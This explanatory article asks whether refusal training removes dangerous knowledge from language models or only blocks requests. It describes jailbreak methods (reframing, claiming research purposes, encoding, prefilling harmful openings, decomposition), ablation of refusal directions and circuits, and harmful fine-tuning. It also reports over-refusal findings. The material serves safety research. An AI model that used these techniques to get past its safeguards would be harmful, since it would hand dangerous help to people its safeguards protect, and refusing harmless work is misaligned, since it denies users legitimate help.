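# Does refusal training remove dangerous capabilities from language models or only block direct requests?

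## What is the difference between refusing a task and being unable to do it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When companies turn these models into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, they also train them to decline requests for help with things such as weapons, fraud and attacks on computer systems. This is called refusal training. Assistants trained this way will usually politely decline when someone asks directly for dangerous help.

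A model's refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. A chemist who declines to explain a synthesis and a passer-by who never studied chemistry both leave the question unanswered, but only the chemist might answer if asked in a different way. It is hard to tell from outside which of them a model resembles, though the way developers train models gives some reason to suspect it is the chemist.

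### Where the knowledge and the refusals come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. To predict a chemistry textbook or a working program well, the model has to learn some chemistry and some programming. Pretraining takes up most of the training time. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole process for one family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. For the larger model, everything up to the finished "base model" took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine, including repeat runs to choose settings.

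A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate the replies in example dialogues, some of which pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, reports that making around 5% of the examples such pairs is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts, typically with no loss of general ability. Reinforcement learning usually follows. Human raters, or in some versions an AI system, compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. Further training then makes the answers that the second model scores highly more likely. If the raters prefer refusals to harmful answers, refusals become more common.

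Neither step asks the model to forget anything. The supervised step minimises, over all the training examples,

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired reply. For a harmful prompt the desired reply is a refusal, so the loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable. Losing its chemistry would not help the model here: it would then write bad chemistry, which is still not a refusal. And the ordinary examples in the same mix, some of which need chemistry, push against forgetting. The easier solution is to pick out prompts of a certain kind and decline them. This is an argument about what the training rewards, and it does not settle what any particular model has learned.

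Models also learn to refuse from a limited sample of harmful prompts, whereas their knowledge comes from trillions of tokens on all kinds of subjects. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) raise this problem of limited coverage in *Position* when discussing reinforcement learning, where the model that predicts raters' preferences may get them wrong in situations its examples didn't cover.

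The superficial alignment hypothesis is a more general version of this idea. *LIMA* (2023) defined it as the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. The paper's training set had just 1,000 examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can call the model. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. Base models could already reach strong scores, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude, making the abilities much easier to reach. Refusal training might make some abilities harder to reach, though the tasks in this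 study were mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of them harmful.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They found that reasoning keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples and that suitable post-training helps models take in new knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) attributes a large part of what post-training does, especially for safety, to superficial changes, but not all of it. If post-training can add ability, it can presumably also remove some, so general principles won't settle whether refusal training does.

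The effects of further training are more informative. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Mid-Training* that developers still do most safety training after pretraining, and that a model can quickly lose its safe behaviour if later fine-tuning includes little or no safety data, even when the aim is only to improve general ability. Such general data is unlikely to teach harmful skills, so any the model shows afterwards were probably there before. However, these studies usually measure how often attacks succeed, which is weak evidence of how good the answers are.

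### Capability and willingness

Capability is what a model can do when it attempts a task, even if it would usually decline. Willingness is how often the model attempts a given request rather than declining it, which testers can measure. The term doesn't imply that the model has wishes.

"I can't help with that" could express either refusal or inability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a reply as a refusal only if it declines on grounds of harm, and records limits on the model's abilities separately. The paper adds that the lack of an explicit refusal does not prove willingness. A model can also give partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move towards training models to give whatever help stays within safety limits, with cautions and safer alternatives, where an older model would have refused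 outright.

Testers can measure a model's capabilities without interference from refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to help but not to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes its helpful-only version as one without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, in which case they have to build a helpful-only model specially for testing.

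Some refusals do not come from refusal training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Anthropic puts stricter safeguards around Fable, the public model. When LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 on its biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggested that a separate filter had blocked the requests before the model began work. Such a filter changes what users receive without changing what the model can do.

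Safety tests usually report the violation rate, the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer, which depends heavily on what the grader counts as harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, ran two automatic graders over the same answers, one for harmful content and the other for compliance, and the scores did not match. Some of their models, after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, answered safety prompts with a single character. The harm grader marked many of these answers as unsafe, which made the models look dangerous when they were failing to produce an answer at all.

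### Two models with the same score

Suppose a grader counts an answer only if it is harmful and also correct. Then

correct harmful help = share answered × accuracy when answering

The first factor reflects willingness and the second capability. Two quite different models can have the same product:

| | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Correct harmful help | If refusals disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
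| Model A | 3% | 80% | 2.4% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 3% | 2.4% | 3% |

Model A can answer correctly but refuses nearly every request, while Model B attempts most requests and nearly always gets the answer wrong. If refusals were removed, Model A would give about 33 times as much correct harmful help as before, and Model B would give only a quarter more.

The last column assumes that each model would do as well on the prompts it refused as on the ones it answered. That may be false, because the answered prompts could be the easy ones. LatchBio could not fairly compare Fable 5.1 with an earlier model on one of its benchmarks, because Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks, and those were too few and too different from the rest. Without the assumption, we can only give a range for a model's true accuracy, and the range widens as the model refuses more. A's accuracy could be anywhere from 2.4%,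 if it would have failed every prompt it refused, to 99.4%, if it would have got them all right. B's range is 2.4% to 22.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the top of the range on several biology tests, counting refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model.

Real models can come close to the example. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of one coding model to insert a known type of security flaw into safe code, to produce training data for flaw detectors. The largest model refused every time and the smallest almost never did. A test that counted harmful outputs would have given the largest model a perfect score. When the researchers disabled the refusals, the largest model succeeded about nine times in ten, and the smallest between a quarter and half of the time. This preliminary study covered only one task and one model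 family, but it shows that the model that refuses most often can also be the most capable of the task once its refusals are disabled.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

This matters even if refusals don't disappear altogether, because a user might get around them by asking indirectly. Three methods are common. Reframing means changing the stated purpose, so that the request becomes a hypothetical case or a piece of analysis while its content stays the same. Another method is to obscure the wording, so that the request no longer looks like the ones the model learned to decline. Decomposition means asking for help with components that each look harmless. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Decomposition fits that definition awkwardly, since the model may have had no reason to refuse any single part.

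How useful the answers are depends on what refusal training did to the model, and there are three hypotheses worth separating.

If refusal training deletes the ability, the model's accuracy when it does answer drops to roughly that of a model that never learned the subject. The model may still answer indirect requests, but its answers will be poor, and changing the request's wording or stated purpose will not improve them.

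Refusal training might instead only block access to a capability. The model would then answer fewer questions, but its answers would be as accurate as before. An indirect request that got an answer should therefore get one about as good as a helpful-only model's answer to the direct question. Siddiqui and colleagues favour this view, writing that training on demonstrations or preferences has mostly suppressed capabilities rather than removed them. Research on the internals of models that refuse also suggests this. A similar gap between what models represent internally and what they answer appears in harmless tasks. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that simple classifiers reading the internal states of language models could distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones well. The models' own answers did not distinguish them well, and post-training made those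 answers worse on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, however, post-training corrected their answers.

The third possibility is that refusal training blocks access to a capability and also damages it somewhat. Indirect requests would then get answers that are worse than a helpful-only model's but better than guesswork. Zhao and colleagues warn that safety fine-tuning focused on refusals can interfere with general reasoning, which is some reason to expect damage, although *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that general ability typically survives. Damage does not seem inevitable. Using a method that trains on safety and general tasks together before post-training, Zhao and colleagues cut successful attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model from 25.4% to 4.9% while its general score rose from 70.3 to 77.1, though the general tasks may well account for the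 rise.

Obscured wording can make a question harder to understand, which would lower accuracy even in a model whose knowledge is intact, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself establish the third hypothesis. Researchers can check for this by giving a helpful-only model the same obscured question. If that model does just as badly, the wording caused the drop.

Deleting a dangerous capability is hardest to justify when a user can split the task into ordinary questions, because a model that could no longer answer those questions would be a worse assistant for everybody.

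### Why there is seldom a separate capability to delete

Most dangerous tasks draw on ordinary competence in chemistry, biology or programming. Zhao and colleagues give the example of helping someone who is locked out of an account, which takes knowledge of how authentication works. The same knowledge would help someone break into another person's account, and a model also needs it to recognize that a request is really about a break-in. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need and which could also help someone make a pathogen. They add that even after knowledge is successfully deleted, a model might work it out again from harmless facts that remain.

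*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models produce different types of harmful answers through a shared mechanism, separate from the rest of the model's abilities. If so, developers might be able to remove that mechanism. But a mechanism used for both fraud and weapons is unlikely to store the model's knowledge of chemistry. Without it, a model might stop writing harmful answers but still answer separate, innocent-looking questions from which a person could piece together a harmful answer.

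## What does refusal training change inside a model?

If refusal training deletes dangerous knowledge, it should change a model's behavior wherever the model would have used that knowledge, whereas if it only blocks access, it should mostly change whatever triggers a refusal. Researchers can look for these differences in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. They compare a model before and after refusal training, or alter the numbers it computes while producing an answer and observe how its refusals change.

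### The first few tokens of an answer

An influential comparison of this kind dates from 2024. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took two models of about seven billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and set each base version beside the chat version that its developer had trained to refuse. They used 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer that another model had written. Both versions processed each answer one token at a time, and at every position the researchers recorded the probabilities each version gave to the next token. They measured the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

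D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the chat version assigns to token v, q(v) is the probability the base version assigns to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two versions make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

The gap between the chat and base versions' predictions was large over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that. Training had changed how the model begins its reply to a harmful request, but had much less effect on how it predicted the rest of a harmful answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training deleted the technical content, because most of that content comes after the opening, and a model that had lost it should predict it badly. However, the averages include both ordinary and technical words, so they could hide a small loss of specialist knowledge.

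Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They also showed that a refusal's opening words can sharply reduce harmful replies from base models, which have had no refusal training. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers had the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma continue replies that opened in a similar way. With no fixed opening, the violation rate was 68.6% for Llama 2 and 85.4% for Gemma. When the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. All five openings they tried brought both rates below 17%.

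These base models had the same knowledge in both conditions. They looked safe because text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to grant the request, a pattern any model learns from ordinary writing. A developer can therefore achieve most of the reduction in harmful answers by making a few opening words more likely. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat versions' chance of producing harmful content rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part got longer.

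Training puts little pressure on the model to change more deeply than this. People who write example dialogues don't write replies that start to help with a crime and then break off to refuse, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't train the model to stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores replies that the model produces. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would write after a harmful opening.

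Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Six updates could hardly have taught the model the material for 11 categories of harm, so it probably knew most of it already. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful but did not check whether they were correct.

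The shallowness of refusal training seems to come from the choice of examples, since the researchers reduced it by training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This widened the gap between the trained and base versions at later tokens and often made the model more resistant to attack. But such examples teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, which doesn't require removing the knowledge needed to finish it.

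### A direction for refusal

To make a prediction, a language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. We can treat each list as a point in space, so the difference between two lists has a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusals. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations over each group, and subtracted:

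refusal direction = mean activations on harmful prompts − mean activations on harmless prompts

This gives one candidate for each layer at each of several token positions, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusals best on a separate set of prompts. They repeated this for 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

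In all 13 models, suppressing the direction led to fewer refusals and more unsafe answers on 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always declined. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Suppressing refusals hardly affected general ability. For the largest model in each family, Arditi and colleagues report these changes, in percentage points:

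| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC (school science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. The benchmark's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models learn to decline, so the researchers were not surprised that behaviour changed there.

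This is the strongest evidence that refusal training does not delete dangerous capabilities. The experiment used harmful instructions to find the direction, but no harmful answers, so the harmful content the model then produced must already have been in the model.

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether refusal training damages a model's capabilities. The table compares a chat model with its refusals suppressed to the same model with its refusals intact. If refusal training had made the model a little worse at chemistry, both versions would be equally worse and the comparison would not show the damage. Finding it requires a comparison with the model from before refusal training.

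Some evidence also suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction. Llama 2 comes with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's request and includes safety guidelines. On a second set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model with its refusal direction suppressed gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. With the same suppression, the 70-billion-parameter model did so 62.9% of the time without the prompt and 4.4% with it. Qwen models showed no such gap, and further tests suggested that the wording of the system prompts did not fully explain the difference between Qwen and Llama 2.

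Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists but leave open what it represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, since the harmful prompts they averaged over were also the ones the models refused.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires cases where one occurs without the other, such as harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of cases from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the formatting that follows it to close the user's turn.

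At the end of the instruction, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to accept lay near the harmful requests it refused. By the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse the request, and the accepted harmful requests lay near the other accepted requests.

Grouping alone doesn't show that the model uses either signal, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of each. They gave the model a harmless instruction, then asked whether the instruction could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Strengthening the refusal signal should favour "No", while strengthening the harmfulness signal should favour "Certainly". Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but shifting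 them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

Researchers found that some jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its harmfulness signal, so they built a detector that reads this signal. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, the detector classified 75% of cases correctly, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, classified 17.8% correctly.

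*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this difference by suppressing refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

So when a jailbreak works, the model may still represent the request as harmful, which fits the idea that the jailbreak has switched off a block. But a model can represent a request as harmful without being able to carry it out, much as a person can recognise a bomb threat without knowing how to make a bomb. These results are about the block and don't measure how much ability the model has behind it.

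Refusal also takes more than one form inside a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differ. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. These two groups therefore differ partly inside the model, even when their wording is much the same. When applied to the model, however, the directions all had a similar effect, reducing harmful answers but increasing refusals of harmless requests. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core, while additional features affect the style of each kind.

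### Where refusals sit in the network

More recent studies look for the parts of a network that produce refusals. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, processes each token separately. Many researchers regard the MLPs as the main store of a model's knowledge, so finding out whether refusals also depend on them could help show whether refusal training damages that knowledge.

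In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parameters from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the MLPs produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention parameters produced 8. Among blocks of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11 had the most effect, and that block also had the most effect in smaller tests on a second pair of models.

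The results show that refusal is spread across a good number of layers, despite the word "localizing" in the paper's title. Layers 8 to 11 alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100. Refusals peaked at 64 with six of the seven blocks and fell to 61 with all seven, so the blocks' effects do not simply add up. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, because copying the refusals over also copied a tendency to refuse too much.

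*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) began with base models, which refuse some harmful prompts before safety training. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of one set of harmful prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. In each model, the researchers found a refusal circuit, a small group of MLP units that produces refusals by itself and contains less than 1% of the model's parameters. Disabling this circuit reduced refusals on a second test set to below 1% and roughly doubled or tripled the violation rate, to around 90%. Disabling the same number of random units had much less effect.

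With everything else in the MLPs switched off, the circuit refused 100% of harmful prompts. But the search had rewarded it for producing refusals, and a circuit that refused every prompt would also score 100%. The result of disabling the circuit is better evidence, because the rest of the model still had to work in that test.

If refusals start out in the base model, refusal training strengthens something that pretraining already produced. This agrees with what Qi and colleagues saw when a base model continued from an apology. But the refusal circuit changes during training. In Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues found that the circuit's overlap between consecutive saved versions fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 versions. When they searched the same version several times from scratch, the circuits they found shared only 26% of their units on average, though each could produce refusals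 by itself. A model apparently has several overlapping ways to refuse, so finding one circuit does not identify the whole mechanism.

Because of the drift, Yu and colleagues thought refusal training might also change parameters that other abilities need. They tested ordinary ability before and after training, a comparison missing from Arditi and colleagues' table. Standard fine-tuning on refusals lowered scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 2.6 to 4.6 points across the three models, and on the MMLU exam questions by 0.5 to 2.3. Training on preferences between safe and harmful answers left MMLU scores almost unchanged and raised GSM8K scores in two of the three models. When the researchers updated only the refusal circuit, no score fell by more than 1.5 points.

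Refusal training can do some damage, but how much depends on the method. An older technique that updates selected "safety neurons" lowered Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 18.8 points. The resulting model also refused 86.4% of a set of harmless prompts, so some of the lost points may have been refusals rather than wrong answers.

The training method also affects how refusal works inside a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on plain examples of refusals, on examples that first reason about whether the request is safe, and on preferences between answers. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain examples and from preferences resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning examples. To refuse, Llama trained on plain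 examples relied heavily on a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), while Qwen relied mostly on MLPs whatever the training method.

Of the results Nguyen and colleagues report, Llama's fit least well with a clean separation between refusal and ability. After Llama was trained on plain examples, pushing its activations along the refusal direction at the strongest setting reported cut its accuracy on 200 exam questions from 35.5% to zero. The same kind of push hardly changed Gemma's accuracy, and its effect on Qwen's depended on the layer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Llama uses some of the same internal mechanisms for safety and for recalling facts.

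This does not directly contradict the small changes that Arditi and colleagues measured, because they suppressed a direction, while Nguyen and colleagues added to one. Arditi and colleagues found suppression more precise than addition. A large enough addition in any direction can disrupt a model, and a model pushed towards refusal may decline to answer exam questions. Still, the contrast between Llama and Gemma means that a result about separation in one model family may not hold in another.

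### Models that reason before they answer

Most research so far has studied models that start their reply immediately. Reasoning models first write out their working in a chain of thought, which can run to many paragraphs, and the decision to refuse could occur at any point in it.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse, and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, the refusal score climbed, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models that did better on safety tests showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal, and disabling some of these reduced the rate of successful attacks to below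 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

This looks like a block that holds until the last moment and then fails. But the classifier may have learned to detect harmful subject matter as well as refusal, because its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. In that case, part of the high plateau would be the harmfulness signal that Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe. The researchers could see the effect of disabling the heads in the model's answers, so that result does not depend on the classifier in the same way.

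In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied at what point in a model's reasoning its refusal or compliance is determined. They gave four open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, nearly 2,000 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the reasoning helps to determine whether the model refuses. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused, and two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually over the course of the reasoning.

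The two models learned to refuse in different ways, which may be part of the reason. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. DeepSeek documents no safety training for the smaller model, which may have learned its refusals from its teacher. The models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the test on four reasoning models. Suppressing a refusal direction made all four answer more of the harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than on ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, so a model that had scored 80% would score between 56% and 76%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) likewise reports that chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.

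The loss could mean that a reasoning model uses the same mechanisms to decide on a refusal as it does to solve other problems. It could also mean that averaging over long and varied chains of thought gives an imprecise direction, so suppressing it removes other things too. Under either reading, the intervention causes the damage, so the damage doesn't measure what refusal training did. A tester who suppresses a reasoning model's refusals and gets poor answers might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, when the intervention had impaired its reasoning.

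### Which explanation fits

In the models these studies tested, refusal training seems to have blocked access to harmful knowledge rather than deleted it. The evidence against deletion is strong, because the models produced harmful content again after changes that were too small, or of the wrong kind, to have taught it. Blocked access also explains why a signal for harmfulness can survive a jailbreak that removes the refusal.

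It is harder to tell whether refusal training only blocks requests or also damages some of the model's capabilities. The before-and-after scores from Yu and colleagues suggest modest damage under some training methods and almost none under others, but those scores cover only school mathematics, exam questions and everyday common sense. None of these experiments measured a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject before and after refusal training. Their graders generally judged whether a jailbroken model's answers were harmful, not whether they were accurate.

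A block also need not be a separate, removable part of the model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept that some refusal behaviour is modular but warn that this does not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". The redundant circuits, the interacting blocks and the losses in reasoning models all support their caution. They also warn that such findings apply to the particular models studied, which is another reason for caution.

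Those models are mostly small. The refusal direction has been found in the widest range of models, 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters from five families, all released by mid-2024. The comparison of opening tokens used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. The circuit and transplant studies used Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the suppression tests used reasoning models with up to 20 billion. Nguyen and colleagues note that research on whether circuits stay the same as models grow has covered only models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters, with mixed results. The largest commercial models could differ, and outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on them without access to their parameters.

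## Do refusals hold when the stated purpose or the wording changes?

Researchers can test a commercial model without access to its internals by sending it the same request in different words and counting the refusals. If refusal training mostly blocks access to dangerous capabilities, a user who knows what triggers the block can avoid it. These tests mainly measure whether a model answers, not how good its answers are.

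### The same request with three stated purposes

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London not-for-profit that works against terrorist activity online, published results from the pilot run of a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the pilot in CTC Sentinel (2026), and the organisation's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), adds some detail. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The requests covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each test consisted of one message and one answer. The testers did not rephrase refused requests, ask follow-up questions or use purpose-built jailbreaks.

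Each request came in three versions with the same technical content. In one, the user stated a wish to do harm. In another, the user gave no purpose, and in the third, the user claimed to be a researcher. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a wish to do harm and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

Full refusals made up 57% of all responses. In another 15%, the model warned about the danger and then supplied the content anyway, so a grader who read only the opening would have counted these as refusals. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what the testers could find through ordinary web searches in a similar time. People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, points out in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that a would-be attacker can already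 find such information elsewhere online fairly easily.

Two of the 27 models were open-weight models from which community developers had deliberately removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The average model held back on more than half of the requests even when the user claimed to be a researcher, so refusal training evidently has a large effect.

The two stripped models also inflate the averages. Suppose the 17% and 42% cover all 27 models, every model got the same number of requests, and the stripped models complied equally often whatever the purpose. The stripped models would then add about 7 points to each figure, and the other 25 would have complied with about 11% of the openly harmful requests and 38% of the research ones. On those assumptions, the other 25 models were about three and a half times as likely to comply when the request had a research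 purpose, compared with two and a half times in the published averages.

Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, because real users rephrase and persist. That is reasonable for the overall rate, but the pilot is too small to support strong conclusions about individual models. An even split would give each model about 90 requests, or 30 in each version, which is hardly more than one for each kind of misuse. All the prompts were in English, and the organisation that designed the test and graded the responses also campaigns for more testing before release. The gap between the two purposes is more reliable, since it is probably based on around 800 responses for each purpose, with the content held fixed. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the ranking did not depend on whether a model was open or closed.

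Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives. According to Tech Against Terrorism, they refused only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

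### Competing aims and gaps in coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for failures like these, and later work still uses their terms. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean doing badly at something else the training rewarded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of a research or educational purpose as examples of competing objectives, and Hadley explains the pilot's result the same way.

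The conflict is already there in the formula that the developer optimises. In the kind of reinforcement learning behind GPT-4, the developer maximises roughly

raters' reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Those terms keep the model from losing its general abilities. But they also make it costly to break off with a refusal at a point where ordinary text would carry on, so a refusal that gains in the first term can lose in the others.

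The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so a model can understand some requests that it never learned to decline.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas with 30 methods, including a plain request as a control, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the developers' red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, and labelled the replies by hand. To test competing objectives, they gave GPT-4 rules about the form of its reply that made a refusal hard to write. It answered 25% of the prompts, compared with 3% when they asked directly and none when they reversed the rules. To test mismatched generalisation, they disguised the prompts in a common encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could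 not understand the encoded text, so GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to attack with this method.

For each of the 32 prompts, at least one method worked on each model. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other methods worked. Wei and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that the strongest models lose little accuracy under a jailbreak.

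The terrorism pilot provides some support for both causes. The answers that warn of danger and then comply look like the result of competing objectives. A simple gap in safety training would more likely produce an answer with no warning.

The unevenness by subject looks more like mismatched generalisation. Lenient policy could explain some of it, because people often have innocent reasons to ask about privacy or knives, but it can hardly explain the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons. Davies (2025) describes a similar pattern in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute. His team needed about five hours to get one model to help with a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to where the company had invested effort.

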